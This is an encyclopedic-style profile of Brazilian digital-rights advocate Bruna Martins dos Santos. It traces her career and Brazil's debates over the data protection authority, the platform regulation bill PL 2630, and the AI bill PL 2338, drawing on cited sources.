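# Bruna Martins dos Santos on platform and AI governance from Brazil

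## Career, institutions and the campaign for a data protection law

Bruna Martins dos Santos is a Brazilian digital-rights advocate who trained in law. She is based in Berlin and works as Policy and Advocacy Manager at WITNESS, an organisation that promotes the use of video and technology to defend human rights. She has campaigned in Brazil and in international bodies on data protection, state surveillance, freedom of expression and the regulation of online platforms. Some of her work appears under the name Bruna Santos. Her first documented positions were on data protection, where she has argued for a regulator independent of the government it oversees and for giving people outside government a say in writing and enforcing the rules.

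### From the presidency to WITNESS

She began her career in government. The only dated account of those years is the user page *User:Bruna Martins dos Santos* on ICANNWiki, a wiki about internet governance. She received her law degree from the Centro Universitário de Brasília in 2013 and spent 2013 and 2014 at the General Secretariat of the Presidency, where she checked bills for constitutionality and supported online public consultations on draft rules. She also helped organise Arena NetMundial, an informal conference that the Brazilian government ran for civil society alongside NETmundial, the international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo in April 2014. From July 2014 until 2016 she worked in the Executive Office of the President, reviewing bills on social matters that awaited the president's approval or veto. She left before a president vetoed the data protection authority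 she later wrote about.

On the opening day of NETmundial, President Dilma Rousseff signed the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's civil rights framework for the internet. It guarantees users privacy and freedom of expression and requires network operators to treat all traffic alike. In its original form, it also made a platform liable for most user posts only if the platform had disobeyed a court order to remove them. In 2009 and 2010, the government had drafted the text through an open online consultation, which later campaigns took as their model. Several profiles credit Martins dos Santos with a part in this law, among them the Internet Society's *Bruna Santos* and the Open Government Partnership's *Bruna Martins dos Santos*, but neither specifies what she did. She graduated after the consultation, so her contribution probably came late in the process, while she was working in government.

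That consultation is an example of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics take part in making policy. Under multilateral governance, governments negotiate and decide among themselves. Brazil has had a standing multistakeholder body, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), since 1995. Its members represent government, business, civil society and the scientific and technical community, and its executive arm runs the .br domain.

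The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting for discussion and makes no binding decisions. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the world's domain names and internet addresses, and its policies bind the companies that sell domain names. Martins dos Santos trained as a student of the Brazilian School of Internet Governance and as a fellow of both CGI.br and ICANN. She later sat on the IGF's advisory group and on the ICANN council that handles policy for generic domains such as .com.

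Her jobs after 2016 are harder to date. She coordinated the Research Lab on Public Policies and Internet (LAPIN), in Brasília, where she studied multistakeholder processes. By July 2019 she was a policy and advocacy analyst at Coding Rights, a women's organisation that works on human rights in the digital world. She also joined the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), or Rights in Network Coalition, through which Brazilian digital-rights groups lobby together. According to Idec, a consumer-protection institute and founding member, CDR began in July 2016, has no hierarchy among its members and includes more than 50 organisations and individual activists and academics.

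Martins dos Santos then went to the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB) as a visiting researcher on a German Chancellor Fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. An Internet Governance Forum profile from that period, *Martins dos Santos, Bruna*, describes her as an independent consultant and still a member of CDR. She was later Global Campaigns Manager at Digital Action, where she worked on technology companies' conduct during the 2024 elections. She then moved to WITNESS, whose staff profile, *Bruna Martins dos Santos*, does not give the date of the move.

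### The coalition and the law of 2018

When CDR began work, Brazil had no general law on personal data. The federal government had consulted the public on a draft in 2010 and again in 2015, and sent a bill to Congress in May 2016. CGI.br says its privacy seminars, which drew speakers from every sector, supplied material for the text. The coalition launched a campaign with the slogan "Your Data Is You" in its first year and backed the government's bill over a rival one in the Senate.

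In *Personal data protection and access to information* (2021), Santana, Bataglia and Lemos examine how much difference the coalition made. They used records of public hearings in Congress to count who spoke, then read eleven of the coalition's letters and notes. At the 2015 hearings they found advertisers, broadcasters, officials and academics, but nobody from civil society. Civil society groups appeared at two hearings in 2016, two in 2017, and every hearing from 2018 onwards. The Senate hearing of 26 June 2018 had 23 participants, three of them from coalition organisations.

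These figures show that the coalition had access, but a count of speakers can't show that it changed the bill's text. The coalition was also far from alone in what it asked for. Most of the eleven documents carried other signatures, some from companies and trade associations. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, endorsed the bill before the Senate vote and singled out its "well-resourced, independent, and empowered national regulator". With an alliance that broad, it is difficult to credit the result to any one member.

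Martins dos Santos's share is harder still to determine. The Open Government Partnership and IGF profiles both credit her with contributing to the law, and she was in the presidency during the 2015 consultation, but the study doesn't mention her. One of its three authors, Amanda Lemos, was a researcher at LAPIN, where Martins dos Santos had worked, so the omission is unlikely to mean that they didn't know of her. The study's method is a likelier explanation, because lists of speakers and collective letters would miss anyone who drafted those letters or briefed legislators. Santana and colleagues themselves allow for work behind the scenes. On the public record, the hearings and letters can be credited to the coalition and its named speakers, and work can be credited to Martins dos Santos by name only from a year after the law passed.

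### An authority inside the presidency

President Michel Temer signed the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) on 14 August 2018 but vetoed the chapter that created the national data protection authority (ANPD), the body meant to enforce it. The stated reason, according to JOTA's *PLC 53/18* (2018), was that under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose new bodies in the federal administration, and Congress had written this one into the bill itself. Seven ministries and agencies, including the finance ministry and the central bank, had asked for the veto.

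CDR had published warnings against a veto in June and July 2018. After August it pressed for an authority with functional independence and no subordination to the administration, and for an advisory council drawn from several sectors. On 27 December 2018, days before leaving office, Temer created the authority inside the presidency by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once and lapses unless Congress converts it into law.

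The Ministério do Planejamento made the government's case for that design in a memorandum of 6 December, *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (2018). It argued that the authority had to be created quickly because the law would soon take effect with nobody to enforce it, which left everyone uncertain of their obligations. It also said that building the authority from posts that other departments already had would not increase public spending. The president would appoint the directors, but they would serve fixed terms and could lose their seats only by resigning, by a final criminal conviction or by dismissal after disciplinary proceedings. The ministry argued that these protections would strengthen the authority's technical autonomy.

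The argument from urgency and cost is reasonable and explains why the government borrowed staff instead of founding a separate agency. The procedural flaw behind the veto explains the delay, but once the president was making the proposal, it did not require placing the body inside the presidency. The measure also left a gap in its protection for directors. The president's chief of staff opened any disciplinary case, and the president could suspend the director while it was pending and then decided the outcome.

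Congress held four hearings on the measure in April 2019. Congresso Nacional's *Resultado da 3ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019) records that Bia Barbosa spoke for CDR at the first, on 9 April. Congresso Nacional's *Pauta da 4ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019) and the agendas for the fifth and sixth meetings, which cover the other three hearings, list speakers from other groups in the field but not Martins dos Santos. Members of Congress proposed 176 amendments. The measure became Law 13.853, which kept the authority in the presidency. President Jair Bolsonaro signed it on 8 July 2019.

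The following week the news outlet Brasil de Fato interviewed Martins dos Santos about what the law would change for ordinary Brazilians. She was mostly positive, saying, "However limited it is, it is important to have this body", and she expected it to bring legal certainty and better protection for citizens. She said it could now take up complaints that a company or agency had failed to resolve, demand reports from public bodies that handle personal data, commission studies, and teach the public about its rights.

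Her one objection was about independence. She said a regulator needs several kinds of autonomy, including financial, functional and decision-making autonomy. Bolsonaro had granted only the last, which left the authority "capenga" (colloquial Portuguese for "limping"). The outlet added that the arrangement would prevent the authority from investigating the government, and that the authority could become a separate public body after two years, but only if the executive agreed.

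The evidence already supported her on funding. Congress had voted to let the authority keep the fees it charged for its services, and Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the grounds were that fees didn't suit a body that was, for the time being, part of the direct administration, and that it should rely on its own resources. The authority had no resources of its own. Blaming Bolsonaro for the whole design is less fair, since Temer's government drew it up.

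The outlet also paraphrased her as expecting the state to pass less personal data to companies, except to prevent fraud, to protect a person's physical safety, or where the citizen agreed. That was true compared with having no law in force, but the 2018 text had been stricter. Congresso Nacional's *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019* (2019), the report of the committee that examined Temer's measure, lists the exception for fraud and safety among several that the measure had added to that text.

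She returned to the subject about a year later in a Brasil de Fato article that she and Raquel Saraiva signed as members of CDR. The government had just issued the decree of 26 August 2020 that gave the authority its internal structure, and the LGPD was days from taking effect. They argued that data protection should be a lasting state policy, and that the decree's delay proved the government did not yet see it that way. They also wrote that campaigns in the 2018 election had used voters' data to target messages because no law set limits or penalties.

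Their main complaint was that the president would have the final say over who filled the civil society seats on the authority's advisory council, a 23-member body meant to bring outside voices into regulation. They called this a failure of representation. Temer's measure had already given the president the formal power of appointment but left the method of nomination to later regulation, so the government could have used the 2020 decree to limit that power and did not.

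### What later law changed

The authority began work in November 2020, when Bolsonaro appointed its first head. Its own history of those years, in its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), supports most of what Martins dos Santos had said. The ANPD writes that nobody outside could overrule its decisions, but that it had no administrative autonomy and that the presidency supplied its entire budget and administrative structure. It started with 36 posts and borrowed all its staff from other public bodies.

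Since then the government and Congress have rebuilt it in stages. In February 2022 Congress made data protection a fundamental right in the constitution (Ortunho Junior, 2025). In June a provisional measure turned the ANPD into an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal personality outside the presidency, and Congress confirmed the change in October. Legislators tried to use the measure to amend the LGPD, and Data Privacy Brasil's *Prestacao de Contas Mandato 2021 2023* (2023) describes coordinated work with CDR in response.

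Formal separation did not give the ANPD the means to act independently. It still relied on the presidency for administrative support, and from January 2023 on the Ministry of Justice. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Path Forward for the Brazilian National Data Protection Authority (ANPD)* (2023) examined the remaining gaps in the authority's autonomy and capacity.

The larger change came on 17 September 2025, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made the ANPD a regulatory agency and put it in charge of enforcing a new law to protect children online. Congress confirmed the agency's new status in February 2026. The final text, Imprensa Nacional's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), grants the agency functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy, which covers both kinds Martins dos Santos had found missing in 2019.

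| | Position of the ANPD | Autonomy in law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Part of the presidency | Technical and, from 2019, over decisions |
| 2022–2025 | Separate public body, linked to the Ministry of Justice from 2023 | Administrative autonomy added |
| From September 2025 | Regulatory agency, linked to the Ministry of Justice | Functional and financial autonomy explicit in the 2026 law |

Her reading of the 2019 law was right, and Brazilian legislators eventually wrote the remedy she wanted, though not necessarily because she or CDR had asked. The timing suggests more immediate causes. The agency had just taken on a large new job, and the European Union was deciding that same month whether to let personal data flow freely to Brazil. The European Commission agreed to this in January 2026, as Kanstinger (2026) reports in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*. According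 to LexisNexis' *Commission adopts adequacy decision on Brazil’s data protection regime*, the Commission found effective oversight by an independent supervisory authority. That is a good outside opinion on the agency in 2026, but it has little bearing on the body she was criticising in 2019.

The reforms also do not show whether the old arrangement shielded the government from investigation, as the outlet had predicted. The authority controlled its own decisions from the start. Confirming the prediction would require a case in which the presidency used money or staff to stop an inquiry.

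Some of the old constraints also remain under the agency's new name. The 2026 law created 200 specialist posts for the agency, its first permanent staff. To keep spending from rising, it cancelled vacant administrative posts elsewhere, much as the 2018 memorandum had proposed. The agency's directors still need the president's nomination and approval in Congress. One of the five left when his term ended in November 2025, and *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), the agency's regulatory review of August 2026, lists only four.

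## Platform regulation and the "Fake News Bill"

In 2023, while Brazil's Congress fought over PL 2630/2020, a bill to regulate online platforms, Martins dos Santos was also pressing technology companies directly. She was working at Digital Action, which campaigned with the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, an alliance of civil society groups. Shortly before its summit that September, the Open Government Partnership published the alliance's demands under her name in *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*. She spoke about the Brazilian bill as a member of CDR. Supporters and the press called it the "Fake News Bill", and opponents called it the "Censorship Bill". Her views on the bill, as described here, come from interviews.

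### Five demands before the 2024 elections

Sixty-five countries were due to hold general elections in 2024. The coalition wanted Meta, Google, X, TikTok and other companies to draw up action plans for the world and for individual countries, and it made five demands of those plans:

1. Companies should check their policies and enforcement against international human rights and electoral standards, and deal with election bodies free of political interference.
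2. They should spend in proportion to the risk of harm, whatever the size of the market. That meant publishing safety budgets and staff numbers by country and language, employing moderators who know the local languages, and correcting past gaps between the United States and elsewhere.
3. They should document and archive harms on their platforms, and test whether their countermeasures work.
4. They should expand their partnerships with fact-checkers, independent media and civil society, and respect their partners' independence.
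5. They should open their data to researchers and election monitors, keep accurate public archives of advertisements, and accept independent audits.

These demands rested on the claim that companies underinvest in safeguards outside rich countries. Martins dos Santos wrote cautiously that underinvestment "could have contributed" to the spread of false information, with disproportionate harm in "global majority countries". The coalition's longer list of ten demands, *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign*, is blunter and contrasts billions spent on protecting US elections with neglect elsewhere. Neither text gives spending by country, which the coalition was asking the companies to disclose, so the claim is plausible but hard for an outsider to measure.

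If companies refuse, the longer list also calls for regulators in democracies to step in. Where a government is itself oppressive, it calls for regulators in the companies' home countries to take the lead. The campaign similarly expected pressure from the media and elites in the United States and Europe to raise spending in other regions.

In June 2024 the Global Coalition for Tech Justice (2024) wrote that its pleas to the companies had "fallen on deaf ears" and appealed to advertisers instead. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede published a declaration against the "regression" in the company's moderation.

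### From opposition to support

CDR at first opposed PL 2630/2020, which the Senate took up in May 2020. In a technical note that month, *Combater desinformação assegurando liberdade de expressão e privacidade* (2020), the coalition asked for a wider debate and warned that haste would produce mistakes. The version due for a vote on 25 June required people to provide identity documents and a phone number to open a social media account. CDR's members objected that this violated privacy and restricted access to social media, Brasil de Fato reported. Access Now, Amnesty International Brasil, ARTICLE 19 and other groups asked legislators to reject the text and postpone the vote, in a letter published by APC, an international network of digital-rights organisations.

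The Senate passed the bill at the end of June, including a requirement to make encrypted messages traceable. In September CDR proposed amendments for the Chamber of Deputies, including one to extend the bill's transparency duties to search engines. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) argued that search engines can also spread disinformation, profit from advertisements and disclose little about how they work.

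Arthur Lira, the Chamber's president, gave the bill to a working group in June 2021. Orlando Silva, a left-wing deputy, became its rapporteur, the member who writes the text. The US digital-rights group EFF says CDR and other organisations played a critical part in removing the traceability rule during this stage. The 2023 text included a narrower version, under which a court could order a messaging service to identify the first account that users had reported for sending illegal content.

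The Chamber refused to fast-track the bill in April 2022. Support revived after 8 January 2023, when supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and after a series of fatal attacks in schools. Lula's government sent Silva a proposal that March, and Silva presented a new text in late April.

Silva's text would have required large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services and to act against listed kinds of illegal content, an obligation known as a duty of care. Platforms would also have had to publish transparency reports, explain how they recommend content, and let users appeal against removals. They would have been liable for damage from paid advertisements, and for harmful posts if they failed in their duty of care during a "security protocol", a temporary regime for imminent risks. Other clauses would have required platforms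 to pay for journalism, extended politicians' parliamentary immunity to social media, and made it a crime to spread certain known falsehoods on a mass scale.

CDR now wanted the bill passed. According to Global Voices' *The two deaths of the 'Brazilian DSA'*, CDR considered the text imperfect but likely to improve matters. CDR had changed its position, but the text had also changed a great deal.

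### What she said about the bill

Desinformante (2023), a Brazilian outlet that covers disinformation, interviewed Martins dos Santos about the government's proposal before Silva published his text. She criticised US law for giving platforms immunity even for hate speech. In her view, a duty of care did not necessarily contradict the Marco Civil, because that law had never granted absolute immunity.

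She also warned that platforms might respond with filters that removed borderline posts, adding that "we will only know when the law is tested". Ricardo Campos, who teaches law at Goethe University Frankfurt, told the same outlet he did not fear this, because companies already moderated content with no transparency and the new duties would expose what they did.

CDR shared her concern, warning that a duty of care could strengthen platforms' power to judge what is illegal. Riva's *Referências internacionais em regulação de plataformas digitais*, the coalition's 2024 report on 104 laws from 71 countries and regional blocs, which Martins dos Santos helped edit and review, recounts this warning. The coalition preferred the rules on systemic risk, which deal with how a service works as a whole. On liability, it wanted careful changes that would avoid mass removals but keep some of the bill's exceptions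 to the court-order rule.

When CDR released the report in April 2024, she argued that criminal law should be the last resort against disinformation. According to O Mundo Diplomático's *De 71 países, apenas 2 e União Europeia não criminalizam desinformação* (2024), she called instead for "democratic regulation", including more transparency, due process, and specific policies on hate speech and on political and gender-based violence. She added that progress was harder in the Global South, "where platforms have applied their own rules". A similar complaint was behind the Five Asks, but here she used it to argue for legislation.

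### The case against the text

Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, made a detailed legal case against the bill in *Regulating Online Platforms Beyond the Marco Civil in Brazil* (2023). Barata defended Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which makes platforms liable for users' posts only if they fail to comply with a court order to remove them. Barata saw the rule as a protection for speech, because a company that risks paying damages will remove lawful posts to be safe. The free-expression rapporteur of the Organization of American States had likewise advised in 2013 that only a court or a similarly independent authority should be able to order removal.

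Silva's supporters often compared the bill to the European Union's Digital Services Act. Barata found that the European law keeps platforms immune from liability for content they don't know about, whereas the bill would have made them liable for some posts they had never seen. A valid complaint from a user would also have counted as proof that the platform knew a post was illegal, leaving the platform no room to disagree. During a security protocol, an authority the bill didn't name could have dictated moderation decisions.

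The last objection is hard to answer, and it arose partly from a concession to the bill's opponents. An earlier version created an autonomous supervisory body. Silva deleted it after opponents called it a "Ministry of Truth", but left in the powers that needed a supervisor.

Barata and CDR both opposed making disinformation a crime and feared excessive content removal. Barata also accepted that the region needed platform regulation, "but not the Bill as it is currently written", whereas CDR thought the same text was worth passing. Barata later told the Lawfare podcast that people who question the bill risk being taken for partisans. That would be unfair to Barata, whose argument overlaps so much with the coalition's.

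Natália Leal, director of the fact-checking agency Lupa, told Desinformante that the immunity clause could lead platforms to stop moderating politicians at all, although politicians often spread falsehoods. Helena Martins, a researcher, also disliked the clause but thought the courts could still hold politicians responsible. Martins dos Santos was meanwhile working on a campaign by the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which asked companies to end exemptions for politicians. Her Brazilian coalition supported the bill, even though the immunity clause conflicted with that demand.

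The companies shared the concern about removals. YouTube told its creators that the bill could force it to take down "a large amount of legitimate content". Google added that paying for journalism could make free services financially unviable, and that the journalism clauses would end up protecting people who produce disinformation. The argument about removals deserves weight because independent critics and some of the bill's supporters also made it.

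The claim that the bill would censor the Bible was much weaker. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) reports that Meta gave an evangelical deputy a document listing verses that platforms might have to remove. Yet the bill listed the full expression of religious dogma among its principles, a provision that Riva found in no other country's law.

### The lobbying campaign and the withdrawn vote

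Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative outlet, used the Chamber's entry records, internal company messages and interviews to reconstruct the campaign. It counted 203 visits by technology lobbyists between February and June 2023. The most frequent visitor, Rebeca Mota of the industry-funded Digital Citizenship Institute, had entered the Chamber 255 times since September 2021. File metadata showed that Mota had also written at least 12 amendments that deputies submitted on the day of the 2022 fast-track vote.

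The Chamber agreed to fast-track the bill on 25 April 2023 and scheduled the final vote for 2 May. From 27 April Google spent more than US$350,000 on advertisements against the bill. On 1 May it put a link on its Brazilian search page, warning that the bill could "increase confusion about what is true or false". The government's consumer protection office ordered the company to remove the message or pay about US$175,000 an hour, and Google took it down.

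A website that opposed the bill tracked deputies' declared positions. On 26 April it listed 236 in favour and 193 against, and three days later 223 in favour and 228 against. On 2 May Silva asked to withdraw the bill from the agenda because he lacked the votes.

The timing suggests that the campaign mattered, but these figures can't show how much. Brazil does not require lobbyists to register their visits or the subjects they discuss, so the count misses some meetings and may include others on unrelated bills. The Senate refused to release its records. Several of the outlet's accounts of private meetings rest on anonymous company sources, and lobbyists had reason to exaggerate because they were competing for credit for killing the bill.

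Deputies had other reasons to hesitate. The bill had failed to win fast-track status a year earlier, and Globo, Brazil's largest media group, was lobbying for it and stood to gain from the payments for journalism. Google said it engages with legislators openly and within the rules. It also rejected the method of a university study that accused it of skewing search results. The competition authority and the federal police investigated the companies' conduct, but both inquiries closed the following year, according to *Brazil*, an account by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of the industry.

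Lira shelved the bill in April 2024, after Elon Musk accused a Supreme Court judge of censorship and renewed the dispute over platforms. Lira said the text was "contaminated" by ideological debate and announced a new working group. The working group began only in June, with 20 deputies, most of whom, according to Global Voices, came from groups opposed to regulation.

### Liability before a court order

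The Supreme Court then settled much of what Congress had left undecided. On 26 June 2025 it ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Agência Brasil (2025) reported that, until Congress passes a new law, platforms can be liable for users' posts under rules that the Court set. The Court settled the final wording on 17 June 2026. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, a Stanford database entry, describes that wording in detail. The table compares when a platform becomes liable.

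| | Marco Civil, as written in 2014 | Silva's text, April 2023 | Supreme Court, final wording of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most illegal posts | After disobeying a court order | Court-order rule, but a valid user complaint proves knowledge | After ignoring a complaint, unless the platform shows reasonable doubt |
| Paid advertisements | After disobeying a court order | Automatically, for any damage | Presumed at fault, unless it acted promptly and diligently |
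| Serious illegal content spreading widely | After disobeying a court order | Automatically, if it neglects its duty of care during a security protocol | For a systemic failure, but not for one isolated post |

Massaro and Reis (2025) note in *From Shield to Scrutiny* that the 2014 law already had exceptions, including one for intimate images shared without consent. The Court kept the court-order rule for defamation, email and private messages, so a politician can't make a platform liable for a critical post simply by complaining about it.

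The ruling went further than Martins dos Santos had suggested was necessary in 2023, when she thought new duties could fit within the Marco Civil. It also addresses part of Barata's argument, because the Court ruled out automatic liability and let platforms contest a complaint. But a company must still judge whether a post is illegal before any court has done so, and it faces damages only for leaving up too much. The test that Martins dos Santos said would settle the question of over-removal has begun, but there has been little time to measure the effects because the Court gave platforms 60 days from the publication of its 2026 decision to put the wider duties in place. The law firm Baker McKenzie says in *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* that the decision is final but leaves several practical questions open.

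### Who should supervise platforms

The Court set duties for platforms without creating an agency to oversee them. In 2023 the main candidate for that role was Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. Its president, Carlos Baigorri, considered it the best-prepared body in the federal administration and said it would need to fill its vacancies but not add posts beyond those the law already allowed. Silva thought a specialised agency would be better but expected the Chamber to accept Anatel more readily. In a 2024 report, CDR argued that Anatel lacked the expertise, citing its handling of the 5G auction, and called for a regulator independent of both government and companies, with councils for public participation.

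In August 2025, a video by the influencer Felca about the sexual exploitation of children online caused public outrage, and Congress quickly passed a child protection bill that had been pending since 2022. It requires high privacy settings by default and bans profiling children for advertising. Companies lobbied against this bill too, but every party in the Chamber except Novo voted for it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil One Step Away from Protecting Children Online*, the companies weakened some of the bill's original proposals, including a duty of care towards children.

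The ANPD enforces the children's law, which does not give it a wider role. It now has the legal autonomy that Martins dos Santos found missing in 2019, so it is a stronger candidate for such a role than it would have been when Silva was looking for a regulator.

Congress could still assign the task and replace the Court's liability rules. A newer platform bill, PL 4691/2024, was pending in 2025, but Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil on the Verge of Succumbing* argued that the bill as it stood would do little or nothing against disinformation.

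## Brazil's AI bill, deepfakes and content provenance

PL 2338/2023, Brazil's bill on artificial intelligence, would give the ANPD the additional job of coordinating the agencies that supervise AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Martins dos Santos has no documented statement of her own about the bill. CDR, for which she spoke on data protection and platforms, has campaigned for a stronger version, and WITNESS, her current employer, signed one of the coalition's letters. Her own documented work on AI concerns content provenance, the information attached to a photo, video or sound file that records how it was made and later changed. The bill also addresses provenance, as it would require AI systems to mark the content they generate.

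### How the bill works

PL 2338 replaced PL 21/2020, a much thinner bill that was mostly a list of principles. The Chamber had approved that bill under an urgent procedure in September 2021. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for CDR, criticised it because it required no assessment of a system's impact and left anyone harmed by AI to prove that a developer or operator was at fault. The Senate appointed a commission of 18 jurists, which held hearings and delivered a new draft in December 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it as PL 2338 in May 2023.

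The bill sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Facial recognition, for example, is low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk in mass surveillance (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill bans uses of "excessive risk", which Vilela says include weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and systems that predict crimes. The Senate's text also bans social scoring by the state and systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour.

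High-risk uses include hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and decisions on public benefits. These uses are legal, but developers and operators must assess the system's impact on rights, test it for discriminatory bias, keep records and provide human supervision. People have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. When a high-risk system affects their rights, they can also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation, and regulators can suspend a system.

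A National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), coordinated by the ANPD, would handle enforcement. Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, and Brasil de Fato describes the rest of the system's role as "residual", covering activities that have no regulator. The government has since sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA. This bill comes from the president, so it avoids the flaw that led to the 2018 veto of the data protection authority.

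A weakness of the companion bill is that the ANPD, which only recently gained full autonomy in law, would partly follow another body's strategy on AI. According to the text reproduced by IAB Nacional (2026), a lawyers' institute, one federal body would advise the president on AI law and also approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD to carry out. That body could also ask the ANPD and the sector agencies to consider updating the list of high-risk uses.

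### Police facial recognition

Suppose a city's police connect street cameras to a database of people with outstanding arrest warrants. Software compares every passing face with the database and alerts an officer when it finds a likely match. The Senate's text begins by banning this kind of live identification in public places, then allows it in four situations:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation and no other way to obtain the evidence;
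- searches for crime victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life or safety;
- crimes in progress that carry a prison sentence of more than two years;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

The city's system fits the last exception. But the cameras must scan everyone to find the people with warrants, so the exception permits most of what the ban would otherwise prohibit. The text does require proportionate use and human review of each match.

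CDR wants a ban on facial recognition in public security without these exceptions. Azevedo and colleagues based the case on wrongful arrests and racial bias. They cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ were more accurate for white men than for women and black people. According to the note, 47% of people in Brazil describe themselves as brown and 9.1% as black. The study is only indirect evidence about policing, though, because it tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches a face to a list of suspects.

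In an open letter of 10 December 2025, which its signatory Transparência Brasil republished as *Open letter* (2025), CDR wrote that police had detained black people using systems with "error rates of over 90 percent in false correspondence". It attributed this figure to surveys by public defenders and human rights groups but did not specify what the percentage measured. If it means the share of alerts that were wrong, even a fairly accurate system could produce it. For example, cameras might scan a million people, 100 of them wanted. If the software recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly 92% of its alerts are wrong.

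Better software would reduce that number, but the main danger is an officer who treats an alert as proof. Human review is supposed to prevent this, but officers also made the wrongful arrests in CDR's examples, which is a reason to doubt that it will. A complete ban would avoid the problem, but it would also eliminate the 90 correct alerts and the searches for missing people. The Senate's warrant exception is hard to defend in its present form because, unlike the exception for investigations, it doesn't require a judge to approve the scanning itself.

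The 2025 letter complained of the lack of "minimum technical criteria" and asked for specific rules on AI in criminal investigations and prisons, but did not repeat the demand for a ban. Its 49 signatories included screenwriters, dubbing artists and a digital industry association as well as WITNESS, so the milder wording may have been a concession to form a broader alliance.

### What the Senate removed

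CDR had backed the bill since June 2023 while asking for additions. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the law to presume that individual users are vulnerable in dealing with AI companies, and to name children, older people and people with disabilities among those it protects. They also proposed deleting a principle on the "traceability" of AI decisions, because readers might confuse it with tracing private messages, which CDR had opposed in PL 2630/2020.

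Many senators wanted changes in the opposite direction. The rapporteur's reports, published by the Senado Federal, describe amendments to delete the preliminary risk assessment, in which a company determines its system's risk class before release, and to let sector regulators decide what counts as high risk. Later amendments sought to give business confederations three seats in the regulatory system and to remove the copyright rules. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) notes that those rules would make AI developers pay rights holders for the works they use.

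Senators kept the copyright rules but weakened other parts of the bill. They reduced the preliminary assessment to a good practice. In the last days before the vote, they removed the algorithms that platforms use to recommend and distribute content from the high-risk list, as the opposition had demanded. A critic writing in Brasil de Fato objected that much had disappeared from the list and that firm rules had become good practices. Another article in the same outlet attributed the delay in the vote to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry.

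For CDR, the removal of recommendation algorithms from the bill meant losing a second chance to secure the systemic risk assessments it had backed in PL 2630. The Senate's text requires a company that uses AI to screen job applicants to assess the effects on people's rights, but does not require this of a social network that uses AI to choose what millions of people see.

Supporters of lighter rules make a good point about who should regulate. A bank's credit model and a hospital's diagnostic tool raise different problems, and the agencies that already supervise banks and medical devices know more about them than a new central body would. The Senate largely accepted this argument. Business critics also worry about uncertainty. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that the bill promises predictability but could produce the opposite if left unchanged.

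The argument is weaker on the preliminary assessment. The bill's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, so if nobody has to classify a system, a company can overlook those duties until a regulator or an injured person raises the matter. At a hearing summarised by the Câmara dos Deputados, one speaker proposed making the assessment compulsory but simple, with two years to settle the method. The speaker also wanted the bill's concessions for start-ups and small firms to cover smaller municipalities. These changes would address most of the complaint about cost while still requiring systems to be classified.

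### The bill in the Chamber

A special committee of 33 deputies took up the bill in May 2025 and held 12 hearings by the end of September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). CDR praised the Chamber for opening a debate but objected to the choice of speakers. At the first hearing with outside speakers, on 10 June, CDR counted one woman, one civil society representative and no black or indigenous people. In its December letter, it asked the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to publish his text and leave time to study it before a vote.

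Six months later the text was still not ready. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 and wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate for the final decision. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

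Ribeiro appears to favour a looser law. Lourenço (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported in late November that he had defended more flexible AI rules and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. He had also been rapporteur for a bill giving data centres tax breaks worth an estimated R$7.2 billion over three years. The article is critical of Ribeiro, and a legislator writing an AI law has good reasons to visit AI companies. His changes to the Senate's text will be better evidence of the companies' influence than the trip.

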